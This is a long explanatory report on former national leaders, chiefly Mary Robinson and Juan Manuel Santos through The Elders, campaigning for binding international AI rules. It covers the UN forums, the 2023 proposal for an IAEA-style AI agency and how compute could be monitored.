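# Former heads of state as advocates for international AI governance

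## Who the former leaders are and where AI rules are negotiated

Since 2023, several former presidents and prime ministers have campaigned for international rules on artificial intelligence that would legally bind the states that accept them. The most visible are Mary Robinson, president of Ireland from 1990 to 1997, and Juan Manuel Santos, president of Colombia from 2010 to 2018. Both work mainly through The Elders, a group of public figures that Nelson Mandela founded in 2007. They have signed open letters, met privately with governments and spoken at meetings linked to the United Nations. Other former leaders have taken up AI governance through Club de Madrid, a much larger association of former heads of state and government.

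It is hard to tell whether any of this changes what governments decide, because they hear from many people at once and rarely explain what persuaded them.

Former leaders are people who once served as head of state or head of government. They keep their contacts, their public profile and their experience of negotiating with other states. Claire Ireland, who then directed The Elders' programmes, described the main asset as access. In *Interview with Claire Ireland (The Elders)* (2024), she told Divya Manocha that members can get private meetings with very influential people that most civil society organisations cannot.

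Unlike sitting leaders, former leaders cannot commit a country to anything. They have no vote or budget, and they cannot instruct a delegation or sign a treaty and send it to parliament. In its strategic framework for 2018 to 2022, The Elders presented this as a strength, arguing that people who no longer think about their next career move have no personal interest to serve, so others can trust them. That is plausible, but being out of office also leaves them with nothing to trade.

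A former leader's experience of negotiation also depends on which office they held. A head of state represents the country and a head of government runs it, though some countries give both jobs to one person. Ireland's president is only head of state and can refer a bill to the Supreme Court, but the government conducts foreign policy, and the president needs its consent to leave the country. Colombia's president holds both offices, commands the armed forces and negotiates treaties, which Congress must then approve. Santos therefore negotiated with the authority of both offices, most famously in the talks that ended Colombia's war with the FARC guerrillas. Robinson gained more of her experience of international negotiation in her next job, as UN High Commissioner for Human Rights.

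### The Elders

The idea for The Elders came from a conversation between the entrepreneur Richard Branson and the musician Peter Gabriel. Many communities take their disputes to their elders, and the two men wondered whether a connected world could do something similar. They approached Mandela, who gathered the first members, and the group held its first meeting on his birthday in July 2007, according to The Elders' *Who we are*. Robinson was a founding member. Santos joined in 2019 and succeeded her as chair in November 2024.

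The Elders' *Annual Review 2025* (2026) lists eleven active members, seven of whom have led a country: Santos, Robinson, Gro Harlem Brundtland of Norway, Helen Clark of New Zealand, Ellen Johnson Sirleaf of Liberia, Ernesto Zedillo of Mexico and Elbegdorj Tsakhia of Mongolia. The other four became known for their work in diplomacy, human rights law, medicine and, in Graça Machel's case, as Mozambique's first education minister. The members form the board of a British charity, which had an income of £3.6 million in 2025. The board appoints new members, with no electorate or government involved in the choice.

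Twice a year they meet and settle what to work on for the next six months. A secretariat, about two dozen people in early 2024, supplies analysis and recommendations, but the members decide together. The 2018 framework gave them four questions to put to any proposed subject:

- Does this matter?
- Will it work?
- Should it be us?
- Is this the moment?

The tests under "Should it be us?" are sharper and include whether several members care enough to champion the subject and whether the group can contribute something others cannot.

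The Elders' *Strategy 2023-2027* committed the group to work on climate, pandemics, nuclear weapons and conflict. Within months, at a board meeting in Seoul in May 2023, members issued a statement calling AI without proper global regulation an existential threat, as Zedillo recounted in *Reflections from the Elders' board meeting in Seoul*. But early in 2024 the programme director told Manocha that members had doubted whether they had a comparative advantage on AI, and that the four priorities would probably stay the same. The board added AI as a fifth programme only in October 2025, more than two years after the Seoul statement.

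The Elders work through private diplomacy, public statements and partnerships with other organisations, with particular weight on face-to-face contact. *Our mission* describes personal relationships at the highest level as "critical drivers of change". Staff avoid the word "advocacy" because members prefer to be seen as a quiet influence, though the programme director conceded that "if you strip it back, it is an advocacy organization".

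The framework acknowledges that moral authority carries little weight in some settings, such as with people in the middle of a war, so staff should ask beforehand whether the lack of a strong moral voice is what is holding up progress. For AI, The Elders' *Artificial Intelligence*, the page that sets out the new programme, blames a failure of political leadership and international cooperation. If that is right, respected outsiders might help. But if governments hold back mainly because they fear that a rival will pull ahead, a moral appeal will not address that fear unless it comes with some way of reassuring each side about the other.

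The group also has a thin record of measuring its own influence. Under the previous strategy, the programme director said, "we were claiming impact at times when we didn't have it". Staff have since begun interviewing informed outsiders about whether The Elders contributed to a policy change. They also count press mentions. Media references to apartheid in Israel and the Palestinian territories rose significantly after Robinson and Ban Ki-moon, the former UN Secretary-General, visited in June 2023, but press mentions don't show whether a government changed what it did. Alistair Fernie, the chief executive, reported in the 2025 review that people often told him that year that influence through moral authority fails when leaders do not respect moral authority. He also often heard that the world needs the group's voice more than ever, and he saw some truth in both comments.

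### Club de Madrid and the 2020 "social contract"

Club de Madrid grew out of a conference on democratic transition in October 2001, where 33 current and former heads of state and government met in Madrid. Its membership is far broader than that of The Elders. Club de Madrid's *A World Alliance For Democracy* (2026) lists 132 members from 74 countries, including six of the seven former leaders among the active Elders, all but Santos. Not all members are out of office. Alexander Stubb has been president of Finland since 2024, and Hilda Heine returned to the presidency of the Marshall Islands the same year. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, is a member as a former prime minister of Portugal. Spain's foreign ministry is an institutional member, whereas The Elders accepts no money from governments.

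Members advise sitting leaders, convene meetings and hold an annual Policy Dialogue that ends in recommendations. The meeting of 23 and 24 June 2026 was mainly about how to pay for and deliver global public goods such as a stable climate, and AI was one item among many. In the concluding document, *Governing and Delivering Global Public Goods in a Fragmented World* (2026), members encouraged governments to run AI in ways that protect human rights and democratic accountability, and to address the concentration of technological power. They did not ask for an AI treaty or a new AI agency.

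The club had been more ambitious in 2019, when it joined the Boston Global Forum, a think tank led by Michael Dukakis, the former governor of Massachusetts, in calling for a new social contract for the age of AI. AI World Society's *Social Contract for the AI Age* is dated 9 September 2020. Its signatories include two former leaders, Vaira Vīķe-Freiberga of Latvia and Zlatko Lagumdžija of Bosnia and Herzegovina, alongside academics and Vint Cerf of Google, one of the internet's designers. The partners launched it a week later at a three-day online meeting.

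The central idea was an analogy with TCP/IP, the protocols that let any two computers on the internet exchange data. A shared set of norms and values would do the same for dealings between governments and companies. Club de Madrid's *Transatlantic Approaches on Digital Governance* (2020), the report of the meeting, lists what should follow:

- a code of ethics for developers and users of AI
- a system to monitor governments, companies and individuals
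- recognition of the contract by the UN and the OECD, the club of mostly rich economies
- "AIWS City", a virtual city with its own digital currency

One speaker, the MIT political scientist Nazli Choucri, said the time had come for a UN convention on AI. Stubb, then a professor in Florence, spoke on another panel.

Club de Madrid endorsed the text that December, according to an announcement by its partners, *The World Leadership Alliance-Club de Madrid endorsed the Social Contract*. Boston Global Forum's *The Birth of the Social Contract for the AI Age (2019–2020)* (2025) calls the project a milestone in the history of AI governance but names no government or international organisation that adopted it. By comparison, another panellist at the same meeting, Peggy Valcke, was vice-chair of a Council of Europe committee that was then considering legal rules on AI and human rights. That committee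 had representatives of 47 states and a mandate from them. Its work led to a treaty, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in September 2024.

If the social contract had a lasting influence, it was probably through the people involved in it. Marc Rotenberg, another signatory, later proposed an international panel on AI to a UN advisory body through his Center for AI and Digital Policy. The UN now has such a panel. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) write in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that the submission informed the advisory body's recommendations, though this is the centre's account of its own influence.

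### The forums and what they can decide

A multilateral forum is a body or meeting where many states negotiate. Most such forums that deal with AI cannot make binding rules.

**The UN General Assembly** gives each of its 193 member states one vote. Its resolutions are recommendations, except on the UN's own budget and internal affairs. It can also create new bodies and adopt the text of a treaty, which then creates legal duties for the states that choose to join. So far it has taken lighter steps on AI than adopting a treaty, such as passing two resolutions which stress that international law already applies to military uses.

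**The Security Council** is the only forum that could impose AI rules on states that object, because it can bind every UN member when it acts on a threat to international peace. It has held meetings on AI since July 2023. But any of its five permanent members can veto a decision, so it cannot impose rules on two of them, the United States and China, which have the leading AI companies. Pedro Sánchez, Spain's prime minister, said in a speech that the United States has 74% of the world's AI computing power, according to La Moncloa's summary, *Pedro Sánchez calls for a "responsible, humanist" artificial intelligence* (2026).

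The UN General Assembly created the **Independent International Scientific Panel on AI** to assess evidence for governments, much as the UN's climate panel does. The panel does not make rules. It first met in Madrid in April 2026 and released a preliminary report in July.

The General Assembly also created the **Global Dialogue on AI Governance**, a meeting for governments, researchers and civil society. Its first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Guterres announced several initiatives there, including a child safety pledge and a fund for AI. The Dialogue cannot adopt binding rules either.

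**The AI summits** take place outside the UN. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, focused on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Seoul followed in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. The summits produce declarations and voluntary pledges, which governments can decline to sign, as the United States and Britain did in Paris.

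One other set of talks does aim at a binding agreement. A group of governmental experts meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to discuss a legal instrument on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human choosing each one. The convention's members decide by consensus, so a single state can hold up an agreement.

### Ways in for someone without office

Former leaders reach these forums by five main routes, and often combine them.

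Former leaders can also be invited to speak. The Security Council's rules allow it to hear anyone it considers competent to inform it, and conference hosts have similar freedom. At a UN conference on Israel and Palestine in July 2025, Santos, Robinson and their fellow Elder Zeid Ra'ad Al Hussein were the only speakers who did not represent a UN member or observer state. The drawback is that speakers need a host who wants them there, and hosts tend to invite people whose message suits them.

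The UN or one of its agencies can give a former leader a mandate, with staff and an audience that has to receive the results. The post may be permanent, or it may be the chair of an independent commission, a temporary panel that investigates a problem and recommends action. When Michelle Bachelet, the former president of Chile, was UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, her office published a 2021 report on privacy that recommended banning AI applications that cannot comply with human rights law and suspending the sale and use of high-risk systems. Hickok and colleagues describe the report as a foundational resource for groups that later campaigned for AI "red lines", or agreed international prohibitions. This shows that the report influenced campaigners, but not that any state banned anything as a result.

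**Private meetings.** Delegations from The Elders have met Vladimir Putin, Xi Jinping and Volodymyr Zelenskyy, according to the group's published timeline. In 2025 the group also supported private retreats for senior negotiators of the Pandemic Agreement, and the head of the World Health Organization sent a formal letter of thanks after governments adopted it. The letter is good evidence that officials valued the help, but it doesn't show whether the agreement would have been different without it. For most private meetings, outsiders have even less evidence to check.

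Former leaders can also co-host events. Club de Madrid launched a social contract this way, and four Elders discussed nuclear risk at the House of Lords in October 2025 at an event held with two security think tanks. The hosts choose the question and the guest list, but the governments that attend can still do nothing afterwards.

Former leaders can put public pressure on governments through open letters and joint statements, which need nobody's permission. Before the 2026 General Assembly, 38 former heads of state and government urged governments to back an international panel on inequality, according to Club de Madrid. On AI, five former leaders from The Elders joined researchers including Yoshua Bengio in *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good*.

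Results from this last route are the easiest to claim and perhaps the hardest to verify. In June 2025 The Elders sent an open letter on Palestine to the leaders of Britain, France and Canada. At the July conference all three countries were among those that announced their intention to recognise a Palestinian state, and the group's annual review credits the letter with adding to the political momentum. The letter may have helped, but France was co-chairing the conference and many others were pressing the same three governments, so nobody can isolate the letter's effect.

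## Why Mary Robinson and Juan Manuel Santos took up AI

Robinson is a human rights lawyer, and Santos negotiated the end of a civil war. Neither has a technical background, and both were over 70 when they first signed a statement about AI, in May 2023. Since then they have given much the same reasons for their concern: AI could become as dangerous as nuclear weapons, it threatens human rights and democracy, a few companies hold too much power over it, and political leaders have failed to act. These stated reasons are well documented, but there is much less evidence about who or what first drew them to the subject.

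### Robinson: human rights and unaccountable power

Robinson studied law because she saw it as an instrument for social change, she said in *Mary Robinson (Former President of Ireland) on Long-View Leadership*, a July 2024 podcast interview with the Future of Life Institute (FLI). FLI is an American nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI and nuclear weapons. At 25, Robinson won a seat in Ireland's Senate on a promise to legalise family planning. After her presidency she was UN High Commissioner for Human Rights until 2002, and she chaired The Elders from 2018 until Santos took over.

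Robinson had taken up an unfamiliar subject before, climate change. As president she never talked about it, and as High Commissioner she left it to another part of the UN. She changed her mind after 2003, when women in Africa told her that the seasons no longer came as they used to, and she began to speak of climate as a question of justice. She approaches AI similarly, asking who holds the power and who gets hurt. It is a reasonable inference that her earlier experience led her to AI.

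Robinson dates her concern about AI to The Elders' board meeting in Seoul in May 2023. In the statement The Elders issued there, she compared the moment to the start of the nuclear age in 1945 and called the safe use of AI a political and moral matter, as well as a technical and commercial one. After governments and AI firms met at the Seoul summit in May 2024, she complained in a statement for The Elders that private companies were making most of the decisions "without significant checks and balances". She also said AI could worsen problems such as disinformation and the erosion of democracy.

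The podcast is probably the best guide to what she thinks, because she was answering questions aloud. "I don't understand artificial intelligence," she said, adding that she doubted any of the Elders did. Her argument doesn't need much technical knowledge, though:

1. The people who build AI do not understand it either.
2. They are rushing ahead anyway.
3. Nobody holds them to account.
4. Governments must therefore regulate them, and must do so through the UN, because companies and armies in any country outside the rules could carry on as before.

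She accepts the first step on the developers' word, and it is only partly right. Developers cannot fully explain how a model arrives at an answer, but they can learn a good deal by testing how it behaves. The last step is more open to dispute. The European Union has regulated AI without waiting for the UN, and Robinson herself welcomed its AI Act as encouraging. She also acknowledged that the UN can only do what its members will accept, and she feared that a global system would lack political support.

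The host also asked whether AI might concentrate power in a few private companies. Robinson said she worried about that, "without fully understanding the implications". The question was leading, but she had already said that technology companies should not decide how to proceed.

AI was still a secondary interest for Robinson. In April 2024, two months after she launched an open letter with FLI, The World's *Ireland's Mary Robinson discusses being 'an elder'* introduced her to American radio listeners as focused on the climate crisis, with no mention of AI.

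### Santos: war, negotiation and nuclear command

Santos had experience of military command before he took up AI. He was Colombia's defence minister from 2006 to 2009, during the war with the FARC, and became president in 2010. His government signed the peace agreement in 2016, and he alone received that year's Nobel Peace Prize. In *My message from South Africa*, a newsletter from November 2026, he traced his goal of peace in Colombia to his first meeting with Nelson Mandela, nearly 30 years earlier. Mandela told him that Colombia would never take off without peace.

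Santos signed the Seoul statement on AI, but Robinson supplied the only individual comment published with it. His early remarks on AI were cautious. In January 2024, in The Elders' *Collective resolve can steer humanity towards a better future*, he named nuclear weapons, the climate crisis and pandemics as threats to survival, and added the "potential risks" of AI. He was responding to the Doomsday Clock, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*' estimate of how close humanity is to catastrophe.

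A year later Santos, by then chair of The Elders, helped unveil the Doomsday Clock's new setting in Washington. In his speech, *Every second counts*, he said AI was "racing ahead of our ability to govern it". He blamed new technologies for much of the spread of misinformation, but his most vivid warning was about automated warfare between rival states that together own more than 12,000 nuclear warheads.

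He developed the point in July 2026 at a Vatican meeting of Nobel laureates on AI and nuclear war. In *AI must be developed and governed in the interests of humanity*, he said that nuclear states accept in general terms that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. But armed forces are building AI into the systems that inform and transmit nuclear decisions, which weakens human control the more commanders rely on its output. Nobody understands the effects well enough, and no existing nuclear agreement addresses this use of AI.

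This argument is stronger than the familiar one that a machine might launch missiles by itself. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. A president could keep to that agreement and still order a launch because an AI system had wrongly reported an attack.

Santos also told the Vatican audience that no binding global mechanism governs AI. The Council of Europe's AI treaty leaves out national defence, so it does not really contradict him.

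Santos himself draws an indirect link between Colombia's peace process and AI. In The Elders' *Annual Review 2024* (2025), he wrote that ending the war had taught him to listen, to admit that he might not have all the answers and to talk to opponents with respect. He offered this as a model for leaders facing several threats, including unregulated AI. In the South African newsletter, he added that half of all peace agreements fail within five years because the parties do not carry them out. That might help explain why he wants binding rules on AI and not just pledges, but this is a guess, since he was writing about peace agreements.

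The comparison is limited because Santos led one of the two sides in Colombia but speaks for neither the United States nor China, the main parties to any serious agreement on AI.

### Where their emphases differ

Robinson tends to start by asking who holds companies to account, while Santos tends to start with states, armies and the decline of international law.

The difference in emphasis between Santos and Robinson may partly reflect where they were speaking. Santos's two fullest speeches that touch on AI were at events about nuclear weapons or the Doomsday Clock, where war was an expected subject, while Robinson was speaking to an AI campaign group or reacting to an AI summit. Their concerns also overlap. Robinson said on the podcast that The Elders were "particularly worried" about AI and nuclear weapons, and Santos has objected to treating AI as a race between a handful of countries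 or companies. In March 2026, with Santos as chair, The Elders and their co-signatories asked for a broader idea of AI safety that would include AI's social, political and economic effects.

Staff may also help word the Elders' public statements. The group still uses Robinson's May 2023 comment, word for word, on the page for the AI programme it began in 2026. Such prepared remarks are good evidence of the group's position but weaker evidence of a member's private views.

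### How AI joined the other threats

The Elders' board approved the group's current strategy in 2022. AI was a specialist subject in politics for most of that year, and OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until the end of November.

Templeton World Charity Foundation, which helped to pay for the strategy, gives a slightly different account in *Leadership on Existential Threats*, writing that the strategy also considered AI "as a potential threat, as well as a solution". That may be true, but the strategy had no AI programme, and the foundation was describing a grant that began in March 2024, when everyone involved already knew that AI had become important.

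The most direct documented influence on The Elders was a set of warnings from the AI industry itself. In their Seoul statement, the members noted with alarm that the heads of AI companies were admitting that no one fully understood the systems they were creating, a point Robinson was still repeating a year later. The members also cited a statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, in which industry leaders ranked the risk from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center had published it on 30 May 2023, the same week that the board met.

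AI also fitted the group's existing work, so the members could take it up without dropping other work. The statement warned that uncontrolled AI could make an accidental nuclear launch or an engineered pandemic more likely, and The Elders were already working on both risks. They called for a treaty and a new safety agency modelled on the nuclear ones. The Connaught Telegraph's *Members of The Elders to discuss risks to global security at Mayo lecture* (2023) reported another of their conclusions from Seoul, that younger people often know more about technology and have insight to offer.

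In 2024 the group gathered AI, climate, pandemics and nuclear weapons under the phrase "long-view leadership". The Elders' *What is long-view leadership and why are Elders calling for it?* defines it as the determination to resolve hard problems instead of just managing them, the wisdom to decide on scientific evidence and reason, and the humility to listen to everyone affected. Five principles go with the definition. Leaders should:

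- think beyond the next election, for the sake of future generations as well as present ones
- accept compromise and collaboration for the good of the whole world
- show compassion and respect people's equal dignity and rights
- uphold international law, with transparency and accountability
- commit to a hopeful vision of a shared future

The principles don't mention technology. They rest on the idea that the world already has the knowledge and resources to deal with these threats, but leaders lack the will. This suits former leaders, who know about political will but mostly know little about machine learning. The idea fits climate change better than AI. Scientists have known for decades that cutting emissions would limit climate change, but researchers still disagree about how large the danger from AI is and which rules would reduce it, so a leader who follows the evidence has less clear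 guidance. The principles are also so general that almost any government could endorse them without changing anything.

The Elders ran the campaign as a one-year project on existential threats, which cost £1.1 million. That was more than a quarter of the group's spending in 2024 and more than it spent on conflict. The group commissioned a poll of 10,000 people in five countries, made a series of films and held a public event in New York on the eve of a UN summit. Its 2025 accounts show no spending under the heading of existential threats, although staff carried some of the work into other programmes after the project ended.

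The Elders returned to AI through a review of their whole strategy. In July 2025 Santos, Graça Machel, Ernesto Zedillo and Helen Clark met advisers and outside experts in Morocco to discuss whether the group's priorities still made sense. In October the board agreed to add an AI programme. The Elders explained that members had already done some work on AI, and that the subject fitted their view that such threats call for better leadership and cooperation. The group first spoke about AI while Robinson was chair and made it a permanent part of its work under Santos.

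### What the Future of Life Institute brought, and what it gained

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was already well known for a March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems when it partnered with The Elders. According to FLI's *Annual Report 2024* (2026), the partnership began in 2024, and its first initiative was the joint letter to world leaders that February. The Elders had first spoken publicly about AI almost nine months earlier. Someone from FLI may have spoken to members before Seoul, but the Seoul statement doesn't mention the institute.

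FLI did bring expertise, money and a campaign. The films that the two organisations made together feature specialists. The Elders' *Long-view leadership* lists two for AI: Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who co-wrote the standard university textbook on the subject, and Kate Kallot, whose company Amini works on the shortage of environmental data in Africa. Russell was a natural choice because he has long warned about losing control of advanced AI. But the films date from the 2024 campaign, so they are evidence that he helped The Elders make their case, not that he persuaded them to take up the issue.

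The institute also gave The Elders $294,160 for the project, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Elders* (2025). Templeton gave $258,871, and the Packard Foundation's *The Elders Foundation* (2023) records another $150,000 for a campaign and symposium on existential threats. These grants total about $703,000, which roughly matches the £554,000 in earmarked grants that The Elders spent on the project in 2024. If these are the same funds, FLI paid for about a fifth of the project. The Elders paid nearly half the cost from their own general funds.

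In return, FLI got an audience it would have struggled to reach alone. Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the institute, wrote an article with Robinson for *Le Monde* in March 2024. That September, he gave the keynote speech at The Elders' event in New York on nuclear weapons and AI to about 200 guests, including UN officials and diplomats. The Elders then conveyed the event's messages to Guterres in a private meeting.

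The joint letter collected nearly 4,000 signatures, compared with more than 30,000 for FLI's pause letter. The joint letter's main benefit was that former presidents and prime ministers signed it and that it placed AI next to dangers governments already took seriously. The institute's annual report covers the partnership in a chapter on storytelling, separate from the institute's policy work. It describes the response as a sign of growing recognition but doesn't credit the partnership with changing any government's decision.

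### Did the cause need famous names, or the famous need a cause?

A sceptic could give a less flattering explanation. Campaigners want famous names because they get meetings. People who have left high office want a cause because it keeps them in public life, and in 2023 AI was widely discussed. On this view, FLI paid for some moral authority, and The Elders got a fashionable subject and the money to pursue it. Robinson's admission that none of them understood AI lends this view some support.

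FLI did fund The Elders and gained access, but the timing makes it unlikely that money or recruitment by FLI was the main reason they took up AI. They took it up before the partnership began, and they made it a permanent programme in 2025, when their only earmarked grants were for climate and nuclear weapons. They may have hoped the new programme would attract new donors, since the same review called for better fundraising, but that is speculation about motive.

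Neither Robinson nor Santos seems to have lacked a cause before taking up AI. Robinson had been in public life for more than 50 years when she first spoke about AI, and she was already working on climate change. Santos had a peace agreement to defend and had long campaigned on drug policy. Neither takes a salary from The Elders, although the charity pays for members' travel, which cost £504,107 for twelve people in 2024.

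The best-documented explanation is fairly ordinary. Their group had already decided to work on threats to humanity, and it added AI after people in the industry described their own product as one. FLI then made the campaign larger and better informed. Personal history helps explain why Robinson talks about accountability and Santos about war, but this is mostly inference. Their long records are good evidence against the charge of opportunism, but don't address the worry that people who take the technical facts on trust depend heavily on whoever briefs them.

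## The 2023 proposal for an international AI safety agency

The one concrete request in The Elders' May 2023 statement from Seoul was for a country or group of countries to seek a treaty creating an international AI safety agency. That country or group would send its request through the UN General Assembly to the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, which would draft the treaty.

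Eleven members signed, seven of them former leaders. They argued that uncoordinated national rules would not be enough and that the industry could not regulate itself. They named the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency as models. Under the treaty, almost every country without nuclear weapons has promised not to acquire them, and the agency checks their compliance.

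OpenAI's leaders had already made the nuclear comparison earlier that month, when they suggested something like the atomic agency for superintelligence, meaning AI that would greatly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. In June António Guterres said he favoured the idea too, but that only member states could create such an agency. The Elders' proposal is unusually easy to follow up because they added a legal route that depended on a government making a formal request.

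### How the treaty would come about

The International Law Commission has 34 members, all specialists in international law and no two from the same country. The General Assembly elects them for five years, under the United Nations' *Statute of the International Law Commission* (1947). They serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. They put existing law into clearer form and can also draft treaties on subjects that international law does not yet cover. An AI agency would need a treaty of this second kind.

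The usual route has five steps:

1. A government puts the subject on the Assembly's agenda. All member states can debate it in the Assembly's legal committee, and the Assembly then asks the commission to take it up.
2. The commission appoints one of its members to lead the work, sends governments a questionnaire and consults outside experts if it wants to.
3. It publishes a draft, invites governments to comment, revises the text and sends it to the Assembly.
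4. The Assembly decides what to do with the draft. It can negotiate a treaty itself, call a conference to do so, send the draft back or leave it alone.
5. Governments sign the finished treaty and ratify it, often after a vote in parliament. It takes effect once enough of them have ratified.

A government can also send the commission a proposal directly, but this rarely happens, according to the International Law Commission's *About the Commission*.

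The International Criminal Court was created this way. In August 1989 Marjorie Thorpe, Trinidad and Tobago's ambassador to the UN, asked the General Assembly to put such a court on its agenda. In *Request for the inclusion of a supplementary item in the agenda* (1989), Thorpe pointed out that the Assembly had postponed the idea in 1954 and done nothing about it since 1974. That December the Assembly referred the question to the International Law Commission, which finished its draft in 1994. Governments adopted a much longer version in Rome in 1998, and it took effect on 1 July 2002.

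The process took almost 13 years from request to working treaty. At the same pace, a request made in May 2023 would produce an AI agency in early 2036. The commission spent less than five of those years drafting and governments took the rest, so a faster commission would not have helped much.

Trinidad and Tobago did not get quite what it wanted, either, because its main concern was drug trafficking, which the International Criminal Court cannot try. The United States and China both voted against the court's founding treaty, and neither has joined. The court can still do useful work without them, but an AI agency would have little to inspect if they stayed out.

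A.N.R. Robinson (no relation to Mary Robinson) was the prime minister behind the 1989 request. He had directed a foundation that campaigned for the court from 1972 to 1987, according to the Coalition for the ICC's *Coalition Mourns Passing of ICC Champion A.N.R. Robinson*. The coalition's convenor doubted that the court would exist without him. That may be an ally's generosity in an obituary, but Robinson's government did make the request that restarted the process. He could do that because he was in office and could instruct an ambassador, while the Elders could only encourage someone else to act. Ban Ki-moon, who signed the 2023 statement, had honoured Robinson as one of the court's main architects when he was Secretary-General, so the members may have had this precedent in mind, though they didn't say so.

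Many of the commission's drafts never get as far as the one for the court did. The commission still lists its 2001 articles on state responsibility as awaiting a final decision from the UN General Assembly. It finished a draft on crimes against humanity in 2019, and the Assembly has called a conference to turn that draft into a treaty, with sessions in 2028 and 2029. In recent years the commission has also focused more on guidelines and conclusions than on draft treaties.

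The route is also an odd fit for the models The Elders chose, because neither came from the commission. President Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency in December 1953, a group of governments led by the United States negotiated its founding document, and the agency opened in 1957. The United States and the Soviet Union together wrote most of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s. In both cases, the countries that had the technology drafted the text because they wanted to stop others from turning it into weapons. The Elders' plan instead started with any willing country and a panel of lawyers. That is fairer to countries without advanced AI, but it gives the United States and China no particular reason to join.

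### Counting uranium and counting chips

The atomic agency's basic work resembles an audit. A country without nuclear weapons that has joined the treaty must declare its nuclear material and where it keeps it. Inspectors count and weigh the material, take samples, and leave seals and cameras so that nobody can move anything unnoticed between visits. The agency's threshold for a discrepancy that matters is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, which is roughly what a country would need for one bomb.

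Even the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspection system has gaps. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme while they were checking the sites it had declared. The agency later gained wider powers of access, but only in countries that agree to them. It cannot punish anyone and has to refer serious violations to the UN Security Council, where a veto can block action.

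Enriched uranium is well suited to auditing because it can't be copied and producing it is slow, physical work. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235 and a bomb typically needs about 90%, so a country has to run large numbers of centrifuges for a long time. Enrichment also sheds particles that inspectors can collect by wiping surfaces with a cloth.

A trained AI model, on the other hand, is a file that can be copied without removing the original. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers it learns in training, takes up about two terabytes at two bytes per parameter, which fits on a portable drive. Inspectors could not tell from the file what its owner intends to do with it.

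The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts advising the Secretary-General, made related objections in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). The group pointed out that governments control much of the material and infrastructure behind nuclear weapons, whereas the most powerful AI is spread across companies and states. It also expected AI weapons to be inexpensive to build and easy to hide, unlike nuclear weapons.

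Supporters of an agency reasonably reply that it could monitor the hardware. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips or more. A handful of companies make nearly all of them, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the most advanced ones. A data centre with 100,000 such chips draws well over 100 megawatts, about as much as a small city, and satellite images can show its buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. An agency could therefore register chips at the factory, require owners to declare large data centres and send inspectors to check that the chips are where their owners say. It could also compare a data centre's records with the training runs its owner had declared.

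Hardware monitoring would work best for the largest training runs. It is much weaker once training is over, because people can copy the finished model and run it on far fewer chips. A chip count also doesn't reveal what the chips are used for, since the same hardware can train a weather model or a cyberweapon. As training methods improved, the same capabilities would require fewer chips, so the agency would have to keep revising its threshold, which the atomic agency rarely has to do. Monitoring could probably help governments slow or check the development of the most capable systems, but it would do little about terrorists misusing an existing model, which The Elders also worried about.

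The proposal also faces a political difficulty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-armed states, including the United States and China, and does not require them to open their weapons programmes to inspectors. An AI treaty that copied this arrangement would exempt the countries that most need inspecting. Without the exemption, many of the inspectors would go to American data centres, because the United States has most of the world's AI computing power. The United States has let Soviet and later Russian inspectors check its nuclear forces, but under arms control treaties that gave American inspectors similar access in return. An AI agency would probably have to offer the United States a similar exchange with China.

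### What happened to the request

There is no sign that any state proposed that the UN General Assembly ask the International Law Commission for a treaty on AI. The commission would have had to give such a request priority. Its *Seventy-seventh Session (2026)* (2026) lists nine topics that members worked on that year, and AI is not among them or among the topics added to the future programme. A government may have raised the idea privately and met no interest, but the Assembly almost certainly never referred it to the commission. Sitting leaders did suggest an international institution for AI in September 2026, more than three years after the Seoul statement.

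In 2024, after the AI summit in Seoul, Mary Robinson, on behalf of The Elders, repeated the 2023 call for an international AI safety body, this time without mentioning the International Law Commission or the atomic agency. She complained that the commitments made in Seoul were still voluntary and said she wanted "binding, globally agreed regulations". She looked forward to "bold and ambitious recommendations" from the High-level Advisory Body, which was due to report within weeks.

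Marc Rotenberg's centre had proposed a scientific panel to this same group. Guterres convened it in October 2023 with 39 members from 33 countries, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. The members served as individuals, and their instructions included considering the possible functions, form and timing of a new international agency for AI.

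The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI published its final report on 19 September 2024 and decided not to recommend an agency for the time being. It proposed seven lighter measures:

- a scientific panel to assess the evidence on AI
- a twice-yearly policy dialogue between governments and other interested parties
- an exchange for technical standards
- a network to build up expertise in countries that lack it
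- a global fund to help those countries get computing power and data
- a framework for governing the data that developers use to train AI
- a small AI office inside the UN secretariat

The members gave several reasons. They did not know whether the hopeful or the frightening predictions about AI were more likely, so they concentrated on near-term risks and opportunities. They were wary of how hard it is to build large international institutions. They also thought governments usually need a shared understanding of the science before they can agree on policy, as happened with the UN's climate panel.

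They did expect this judgment to change if the risks became more serious and concentrated. They suggested three possible triggers: the prospect of AI systems that nobody could control or contain, systems that nobody could trace to a person, company or state, and signs of superintelligence. An agency could then monitor dangerous systems, investigate incidents and verify that states were meeting their obligations. These functions are close to what The Elders had in mind.

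The weak point in this position is timing. The Advisory Body's members warned that a response might come too late if governments waited for a threat to emerge. They recommended that experts keep watch, but they proposed no test for deciding when a trigger had been met, and member states would still decide whether to act. One of their precedents for moving gradually was chemical weapons, which states began to restrict in 1899 and banned with a full convention in 1993. If an AI agency took even a quarter of that time after a trigger, it would arrive more than 20 years late. The case for starting early is therefore stronger than their recommendation implies, although starting early would not have made the major powers any more willing.

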